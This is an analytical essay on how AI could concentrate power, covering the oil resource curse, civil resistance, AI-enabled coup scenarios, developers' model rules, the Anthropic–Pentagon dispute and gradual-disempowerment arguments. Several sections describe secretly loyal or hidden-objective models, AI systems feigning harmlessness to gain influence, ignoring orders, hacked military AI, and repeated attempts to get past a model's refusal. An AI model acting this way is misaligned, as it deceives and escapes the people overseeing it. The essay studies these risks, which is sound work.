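Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Countries with a lot of oil or minerals often grow more slowly and treat their citizens worse than their wealth would suggest, which economists call the resource curse. Some of these countries are rentier states, whose governments live on resource income instead of taxing their citizens' work. Drago and Laine expect AI to put other governments in a similar position, since schooling people brings in little revenue if AI does the work. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They think AI would be worse than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

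Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) is the best-known early test of whether oil harms democracy. It used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, with each state's political system scored from 0 to 10, where 10 is most democratic. Ross estimated how a state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, related to its score five years later, after allowing for its income, earlier score, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a state as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points. He found no such harm from exports of food and other farm products. This fits the dependence argument, because farming employs many people and earns governments little.

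To look for the reason, Ross added the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes to his analysis, and the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding military spending shrank it by 6%. So low taxes and well-funded armies seem to explain some of the effect, but not most of it. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but not led people to demand democracy.

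A bigger problem is that oil states may differ from other states in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no resource curse. They examined 53 resource-reliant states and classed only eight as possible victims. Ross himself had reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant in his data when he controlled for each country's fixed characteristics.

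Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect profits that foreign companies had kept. Comparing each country with its own past shows the same pattern. Andersen and Ross chose the dividing date after seeing the history, but the result holds for any break between 1982 and 1990.

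If they are right, oil does little harm until the government gets the money from it. Similarly, an AI boom whose profits stayed with a few companies would not by itself make a government less dependent on ordinary taxpayers. That would happen once the government taxed those companies heavily or owned them, and heavy taxation is also how it would pay for a basic income.

Falling oil output provides another test. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Because much of the world also became more democratic in those decades, a better measure is the change relative to other oil producers, which was about 9 percentage points on a democracy index after 15 years. Government revenue fell and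 pro-democracy protests increased after the peak, which is consistent with the dependence argument. The countries were still much less democratic than countries without oil.

In Latin America, however, oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, a finding by Thad Dunning that *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports. Dunning argues that the rich in very unequal countries fear that voters will tax them, and that oil money makes such taxes less likely. In the notation above, oil money lowers *c*. AI profits might do the same if the public owned them. If the rich owned them, voters would have more reason to tax the rich, who would then have more reason to fear democracy.

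Oil states also differ greatly from one another in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers are generous when they face a serious threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the early 1970s. This explanation supports the dependence argument, but it is discouraging about AI, which might remove the threat of revolt as well.

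The oil evidence gives moderate support to the idea that rulers who do not need taxpayers are harder to remove. It is less informative about countries that are already democratic. Ross found no discernible harm from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. The oil evidence also cannot show what happens when a government stops needing soldiers, because oil-rich governments have still needed them.

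### Crowds, strikes and defections

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that more people can join a non-violent campaign, including the old and the cautious. When a large and varied group withdraws its cooperation, it can shut down more of the economy. It is also more likely to include people whom soldiers and officials know, which makes it harder for rulers to order an attack and easier for soldiers to refuse.

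In Serbia in 2000, Slobodan Milošević refused to accept that he had lost an election, and miners at Kolubara, whose coal generated much of the country's electricity, went on strike. Police sent to break the strike let crowds of supporters through. The next day hundreds of thousands gathered in Belgrade, most of the police did not resist them, and Milošević resigned. He lost power because he needed the miners and the police and could not replace either with machines.

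Crowds and defections may partly result from a government's weakness, because people are more willing to join a campaign, and soldiers to desert, when they expect the ruler to fall. Non-violent revolutions have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 65% in the 1990s. The average campaign's largest turnout had fallen from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. Chenoweth's explanations include better-prepared governments and campaigners who relied on marches instead of strikes. AI had replaced hardly any workers or soldiers by then, so people can lose much of their leverage while rulers still need them.

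### What leverage would people keep?

People who do no paid work can still vote. Pensioners mostly neither work nor fight, yet governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions, which is a good reason to doubt that labour is the only source of leverage. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and human officials count their votes. Nobody has seen how well elections hold up when hardly any voters work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments in that situation would have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties.

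People might also keep leverage by owning shares or land, but most own little, and owners can lose power even if they keep their assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who kept their estates but lost influence as industry grew. Consumers also have leverage because their spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, but most of them earn that money by working.

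People also have leverage over AI developers because they produce the articles, research and usage records that AI systems are trained on. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that these people should bargain collectively. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the profit goes to companies large enough to exploit it. One journalist refusing permission has little effect, but an organisation representing most journalists could demand payment, reports on how a company uses the material, and limits on what the company builds.

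Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that such alliances do not break competition law, which often forbids independent sellers from fixing prices together. They also want researchers to find better ways to measure how much particular data improves a model. They think regulation alone would be too slow and too exposed to the companies' political influence. Openly available models would not solve the problem either if the best models stayed closed or if only the rich could afford to run the open ones.

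The proposal would work best for information developers cannot get elsewhere, such as new reporting or unpublished medical records. It would do less for people whose writing is already in the training data. It also assumes AI systems will keep needing fresh human material, but developers are trying to replace some of it with AI-generated material. Even if the bargaining succeeded, a hospital with useful records would gain much more than a bus driver who has lost his job.

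### How much labour has AI replaced?

For now, most people can still withhold their labour, as the Hyundai strikers did. AI has affected office work more than factory work, and mainly people starting out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in these jobs had held steady or grown. Other changes, such as higher interest rates, may account for part of the gap. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%, though their records end in 2024. Firms that hire fewer beginners still depend on their experienced staff, who could bargain for protections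 that also cover later hires.

People could use the leverage they have now to secure rights for a time when they have less. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and the public has kept most of the benefit. Alaska's experience is more mixed. In 1976, as oil money was about to arrive, Alaskans amended their constitution to put part of it into a permanent fund, which has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the constitution protected the fund but not the payments. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but in most years since, the legislature has paid less than the old formula would have given.

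## How could a small group use AI to put itself beyond opposition?

A leader could escape opposition by using AI to replace just the soldiers, officials and engineers whose refusal could stop him, even before AI does most of a country's work. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Forethought published in April 2025, examines how a small group, or even one person, might do this. It considers AI systems far more capable than those of the time, which would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and would control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the scenarios are conjecture, although parts of them draw on the history of ordinary coups.

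### Loyal machines and exclusive access

The first of the report's three risk factors is an AI workforce that is loyal to a leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect this by default, because many people will want AI systems in government and the army to follow the law. But they think leaders will push for obedience. In their example, an army hurries to buy robots that replace soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The head of state need not have planned a coup when he asked for obedient robots, since most leaders would like obedient staff anyway.

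The second factor is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. The most likely beneficiary is the head of an AI company. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. If AI systems took over the research, fewer people would see what was happening, and a compromised system could help to build its successors.

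Auditors might still catch a hidden objective. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model to have one and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its internals or training data, did not. This is encouraging for audits with full access, but these auditors were at least as skilled as the people who had hidden the objective, and an outside auditor might not be if the company has much better AI.

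The third factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Rising costs could leave only a few companies able to build the best AI, a government could merge them into one project, or the first company to automate its own research could gain a large lead. A company might also keep its most dangerous systems from the public and most of its employees, but a chief executive or a head of state could insist on using them. That person might then control millions of copies of a system whose abilities outsiders did not know about.

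These factors can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI engineers openly obey him could tell them to make the next generation of AI systems secretly loyal to him, and a president with exclusive access to an AI system could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

### Routes to a seizure of power

Mature democracies rarely have military coups, largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Most routes in the report avoid this obstacle by doing without soldiers.

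| Route | What has to happen first | Who could most easily try it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering openly loyal military AI to seize power | The army deploys autonomous forces that put one person's orders above the law | Head of state or senior officer |
| Activating secretly loyal military AI | The army buys systems from a compromised developer | Head of an AI company |
| Hacking military AI | The army deploys autonomous forces, and one group has far better hacking ability than the defenders | Officials or executives with exclusive access |
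| Building a force in secret | AI can design and manufacture weapons with hardly any human help | Head of an AI company, head of state or senior officer |
| A conventional coup, or the gradual removal of checks by an elected leader | One group has much better AI for strategy and propaganda, or loyal AI replaces civil servants | Head of state or senior officers |

A plotter would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The last route does not need robots. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, often because the plotters convinced everyone else that they had already won. In one of the report's scenarios, officers hack the AI system that most commanders consult and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support.

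A head of state has legal authority but usually lacks technical control of AI systems, while the head of an AI company has technical control but no army. Many people trying to seize power would therefore need allies at first, and those allies would have some leverage over them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a leader could later replace even his closest allies with AI. But the allies could foresee this, and a general might refuse to join a coup if he expected AI to replace him afterwards.

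### Elections that stop mattering

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also described how power could become concentrated without a coup. She imagines a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of large technology companies' AI systems, which are biased towards candidates the companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete by promising the largest benefits. Most people are getting richer and see little reason to object. A few wealthy people decide foreign policy, large investments and which AI systems get built.

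AI could put a small group beyond opposition by letting it buy labour faster. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the work, and very large organisations become hard to run. AI would remove most of these limits, because a company could add AI workers by paying for more computing power. Hadshar compares this to some organisations growing to 10 or 100 times their size while others stay the same.

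Uneven gains from AI could defeat a check on power. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 staff and the company it supervises has 1,000 lawyers and lobbyists. If AI multiplies the company's effective workforce by 100 and the regulator's by 2, the company has the equivalent of 50 workers for each of the regulator's. It could contest every decision, make deals with potential critics and launch new products before the regulator understands the old ones, possibly without ever breaking a law. Courts, legislators and journalists would have the same difficulty keeping up.

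Hadshar expects the rich to have more computing power and earlier access to the best AI systems. A legislature could respond by spending more on AI for the regulator, but that would depend on voters and politicians noticing the problem, and she worries that fast change and deliberate efforts to confuse them would prevent this. If AI never got better than it is now, she would expect only moderate concentration of power.

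It would be hard to tell when elections had stopped mattering. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions in the United States. They found that average citizens had almost no influence when they controlled for the preferences of the rich and of organised interests. Critics pointed out that average and rich citizens agree on most questions, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. A contented public in Hadshar's scenario would pose the same problem, so the useful evidence on whether elections still mattered would come from questions on which voters and the powerful disagreed.

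### How many people have to refuse?

A simple calculation illustrates the report's concern about coups. Suppose an illegal order takes *N* people to carry out, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^*N*, which is about 0.004% (1 in 23,000) for 1,000 people and about 60% for 50. If AI did the work of the other 950, a plotter would go from almost certainly facing a refusal to probably facing none, even though the remaining 50 people were no more obedient than before.

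A single refusal does not always stop an order, because the leader may find a replacement. A refusal matters more when the person who refuses can warn others. People also influence one another's decisions to refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit discussed a plan to storm the Russian parliament and declined to carry it out. The coup collapsed soon afterwards. Soldiers can also obey because they expect everyone else to.

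The independence assumption fails much more thoroughly for copies of one AI model, because they have had the same training and will tend to respond to the same order in the same way. Suppose the developers have a 1% chance of producing a model that refuses illegal orders, and all its copies behave alike. The chance that no copy refuses is then 99%, whether there are 50 copies or a million.

But if the developers succeed in training a model to refuse, every copy of it will refuse, so a plotter cannot pick out the most obedient few, as coup leaders have often done. Whether the model would help a plotter therefore depends on its training and on who can change that training.

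In practice, copies of a model do not behave exactly alike, because their answers vary with chance and with the wording of a request. This variation can help a plotter who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past a model's refusal, 300 attempts would give him about a 95% chance of at least one success. A human officer would remember earlier requests and might report them, but an AI system might not, which is a good reason to keep records that several people review, as Forethought recommends. Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several developers. This would restore some independence, but less if the developers use similar data and methods.

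### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution*, a document it published in January 2026. According to one passage, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", a line quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the document forbids absolutely. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether the person is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly.

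This protection has gaps. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model for military use might be one of them. The constitution also gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not resist properly authorised people who want to stop or correct it. This is sensible while developers cannot be sure a model has good values, but it also means that the refusals last only as long as the people in charge of training want them to.

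One could make the constitution harder to change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early for that, because the document is at best a second draft and will need corrections. He is probably right, but keeping the rules easy for engineers to correct also lets a future chief executive easily remove them.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Its late-2025 version rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes, and requires the models to comply with applicable laws. These rules would forbid much of what a plotter might ask for, but they depend on OpenAI in the same way.

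Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when their users order them to. They warn that agents could otherwise become "AI henchmen". Law is a more public standard than a company's view of legitimacy. But a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first, and Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup, such as building secret loyalties into an AI system, may be legal. An AI system would also have to judge what the law requires when a president and a court disagree.

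There is little evidence about whether models would refuse in practice to help with a coup, and most of it concerns smaller offences. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) asked people and AI models to report the results of die rolls on behalf of someone who would earn more from higher numbers. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, the models obeyed far more often than the people did. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it more than a general appeal to ethics did. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and cheating at dice is much less serious than helping with a coup. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an AI workforce would refuse as often as a human one.

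### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also refuse to let customers use its models for certain purposes. In 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks collapsed. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally uses for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

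In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI is too unreliable for unsupervised weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democracy. In court, the company said the government was punishing it for its public statements. In its latest petition, it argues that the government's reading of the law gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

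The Department said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Department cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, described Anthropic's restrictions more broadly than the company does, saying in a CNBC interview that they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply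 Chain Risk* (2026).

Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivering it. The dissenting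 judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remained in force as of 20 November. The Department had already planned to move its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

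The case matters here because the majority treated a model's tendency to refuse as a possible security risk, while Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders as a safeguard. Both concerns are reasonable. A model that can refuse an illegal order may also refuse a lawful one by mistake, and in a war such a mistake could kill people. Nothing in the case suggests that anyone at the Pentagon was planning to seize power.

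The case also tests Forethought's hope that contracts would restrain governments because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Without changing Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon penalised the company and turned to its competitors. Contractual limits will therefore probably restrain a government only if most of the leading developers insist on them.

### Objections to the coup scenarios

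If several companies have equally good AI, none of them can easily overpower the others or the state. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading developer, but replies that the number of developers may shrink, and that even if it doesn't, executives or officials could abuse their positions. The Pentagon dispute supports the point about officials. Although competition makes it harder for one company to secretly gain control of an army, a head of state can more easily find a company that will supply what another refuses.

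Building an army without anyone noticing would also be difficult, because factories need land, electricity, materials and deliveries. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could do the building, so no worker could report it. They also suggest that a company might openly build factories for ordinary robots and convert them to weapons later. This is more plausible than building in secret, because customers and investors would pay for the factories. But regulators could see them too, and the speed of conversion is a guess. Even with faster research, concrete would take time to set and new weapons would need testing. If a secret force proves impractical, the remaining military routes require an army to automate first, which gives legislators time to set conditions.

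A further objection is that AI capabilities spread quickly, so nobody would stay ahead long enough to use them in a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and that a lead of months could become enormous if AI begins to speed up its own development. Companies may never release the most dangerous capabilities at all. This reply depends heavily on the speed-up, because a few months' lead would be much less useful to a plotter if progress stayed at its 2025 pace. The three researchers want strategic abilities to spread widely, but not the ability to design weapons, which could help terrorists.

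Finally, a government could use coup prevention as an excuse to increase its control. It might take over AI companies on the grounds that their executives were dangerous, or use records of people's requests to AI systems to watch its opponents. The paper warns that merging AI development into one government project would make a coup more likely. It recommends that legislators from all major parties, courts and independent auditors share oversight, and that rules prohibit using government AI for partisan purposes.

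They are also wary of letting a committee decide what an AI system's rules mean. If a supreme court claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, human soldiers would probably ignore it, but AI systems trained to defer to the court would help it take over. One alternative, which the authors admit is less well defined, is to train the systems to predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith. They recommend testing systems on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them. Somebody would still have to decide which answers were correct, and a government that wanted more control would have a strong incentive to take that role.

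## How could an automated economy override opposition without anyone planning it?

In an automated economy, opponents might lose even if nobody set out to beat them, whereas a coup needs someone who wants power. Managers would replace staff to save money, rivals would copy them, and people who objected might find that nobody could give them what they asked for. Writers on AI have told this story in four main versions since 2016, with each later version explaining something the previous one left open. All four are conjecture, but one step in the latest version, the use of company money to win favourable policy, can already be checked against events.

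### A company without people

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post inspired by Nick Land, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its final customer is a mother taking her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time because it is profitable. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing even though its output no longer serves anyone.

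People who object to this economy have trouble finding anyone to regulate. Alexander imagines that a government bans Uber, and a programmer releases a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and pays strangers for computing power. Alexander thinks the police could arrest the programmer but could stop the app only by arresting every driver and passenger. This seems too pessimistic, because drivers have number plates and fining a few hundred would deter many others. One of Alexander's real examples was the DAO, an investment fund with no managers that ran on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Weeks after his post, an attacker took about a third of its money, and most of the people running Ethereum agreed to alter the network's records to get it back.

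Alexander had doubts of his own. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve some human demand, directly or indirectly. A steel company and a mining-robot company that traded only with each other would form a closed loop, which nobody would pay to set up because there is no demand for it. People also had to invest in the first company, so every chain of ownership should end with human shareholders, although he added "is this right?" He thought closed loops could still arise by accident, and mentioned two pricing programs that had reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million. But he mostly expected superintelligent AI to arrive before such an economy had time to form.

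He also worried about gradual drift. A hundred layers of companies might separate a raw-materials firm from its human customers, with each layer slightly misjudging what the one before it wanted. If each layer kept 99% of the previous layer's intent, about 37% (0.99^100) would be left after 100 layers. The result depends heavily on how much each layer keeps. At 99.9% per layer, about 90% would be left, and at 95%, less than 1%.

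This toy model assumes that intent is a single quantity, that every layer loses the same share of it, and that errors never cancel out or get corrected. The assumption that errors are never corrected is the most doubtful. Coffee passes through many firms and still arrives as coffee, because a café that received something else would stop paying. If a check like this restored the full intent after every ten layers, intent would never fall below about 90%. But customers correct only what they notice and care about. A café owner can taste that coffee is bad but can't taste that a distant supplier polluted a river, so people living beside that river would have more reason to fear drift than customers would.

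### When the figures look good

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the checks themselves might fail because trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which one works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make his society better is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goals. An automated police force whose managers want fewer complaints could reduce them by preventing crime, but it could also hide its failures and intimidate people who complain. Investors might pay for projects to improve the world while their AI advisers merely convinced them that the projects were working.

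In Christiano's scenario, unlike Alexander's, people who object often do not know what they want to stop. Many sense that something has gone wrong and support populist reforms, but the reforms are badly aimed because hardly anyone understands the system. Educated people sincerely disagree about whether there is a problem, partly because everyone really is getting richer for a while. A country that slows down also falls behind the others economically and militarily. Nobody has to censor the critics, because they cannot say which change would help.

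The second half of the post is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to get it. Testing for good behaviour might then favour systems that are good at appearing harmless. Christiano imagines a war or cyberattack eventually causing many of these systems to fail at once, or generals giving an order that their automated forces ignore. A commenter argued that the post's wording hides how much the outcome depends on force. The criticism is fair, because without force to stop them, people who had worked out what was wrong could try to switch the systems off.

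Christiano described what might happen if developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what their users want. In the next version, things could go wrong even if developers mostly succeed.

### Why boards stop checking

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories about a "production web", a group of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Software takes over management, then engineering. The workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. The companies actually pursue whatever objectives their training happened to produce, which are roughly to make as much as possible. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and oxygen. The ending stays the same when Critch changes the details so that engineers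 lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of being left behind.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His clearest example, which he gave when discussing the post, concerns company boards. At first, a board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that the software's decisions are the ones the members want. These meetings slow the company down, so when rivals stop holding them, the board tells its own chief executive to act without them too. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. The board accepts this to keep up, though every board wishes the others would go back to checking.

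Suppose, for illustration, that two rival companies are each worth 10 to their owners if both boards keep checking and 8 if neither does. If only one board stops, its company is worth 12 and the other 5. Each board does better by stopping, whether its rival checks (12 instead of 10) or not (8 instead of 5), so both stop and each company ends up worth 8. Replacing the board members would not help, because the new ones would face the same incentives. The boards could agree to keep checking, but competition law may forbid some agreements between rivals. Critch thinks research on how to reach such agreements is more neglected than research on making individual AI systems obedient.

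In his stories, objectors' lawsuits fail because courts applying American competition law mainly consider whether consumers are worse off, and prices are very low. In one version people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but this would mean a civil war against both the companies and everyone who depends on them. Countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organisations build so many free houses that property prices fall, then co-opt homeowners with cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to keep them from pressing for regulation. The same organisations also send armed drones to some heads of state, so this version does involve some planning.

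### Would a loyal company abandon its shareholders?

Christiano asked Critch why a company that was aligned with its shareholders would stop serving them. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate and to reinvest most of their profits, but argued that this does not determine who eventually benefits. If every machine in the company is trying to benefit the shareholders, and the company still stops serving them, there should be some step at which that aim disappears. Christiano could not find that step in the stories. A loyal AI chief executive would tell the board that things were going badly. If food or oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them for its owners as it had put into building factories.

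Critch replied that the chief executive would be obeying the board's instruction to go faster, and would no longer meet the board often enough to have that conversation. He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. A system that is 99.99% reliable might still go wrong, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is the same calculation as the one about a hundred layers, and it also assumes nobody corrects the errors.

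Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they actually want is a standard example of misalignment. On his view, Critch had described a failure to build loyal AI and blamed it on competition. Another participant suggested that he and Critch had different ideas of how much work the checks would take. If a small team could do them in a couple of days, it is natural to say that the software was nearly aligned and that competition caused the harm. If they took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the software was badly misaligned to begin with.

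They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average saver reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%. He estimated that your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, your share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his case. Taxes already move more money than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

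Critch accepted that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He worried more about the early years, when a business culture devoted to growth might arise in one country and make it slightly stronger than its rivals. Those rivals would then copy the culture, and each step would be too small to alarm a government. Christiano asked why businesses with that culture would grow faster than people who also invest but have other goals. He also doubted that American and Chinese companies would cooperate better than their governments do, because a company that gave its best ideas to foreign rivals would lose money. Critch suggested that groups with simple shared goals find it easier to cooperate, but he did not give the concrete example Christiano wanted.

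The researcher Carl Shulman added that a few large states control most of the world economy and have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these states' leaders in time. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

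Christiano and Shulman seem to me to have the stronger argument, since Critch never quite explains why a loyal company would turn against its owners. But the dispute is only about owners, and a company could serve its shareholders perfectly while ignoring a neighbour who owns no shares and objects to its new factory. Even if Christiano is right, an automated economy could override most people's opposition unless the state protects them.

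### From the economy to the state

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would. A shorter version of their argument, *Position* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need their work and thought.
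3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several go wrong together, people could lose the ability to influence what happens to them and, in the end, to survive.

Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, even though machines took over many jobs. Those machines did narrow tasks, so workers could move to others. AI might also learn the tasks workers move to, and workers would then no longer receive most of the income. They would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what they wanted.

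Several things besides competition encourage companies to automate. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy software for the price of the computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for AI systems. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and a stronger reason to automate.

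Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people become richer but have less influence over the economy. If their total income grew fivefold while the economy grew fiftyfold, their share would fall to a tenth of what it had been, and most investment would follow someone else's priorities. In the absolute case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities. Objectors have little economic leverage in either case. An industry that many people consider harmful has some difficulty hiring today, but it could use AI instead of workers. A country that restricted AI to protect its citizens might fall behind countries that did not, as in Christiano's story.

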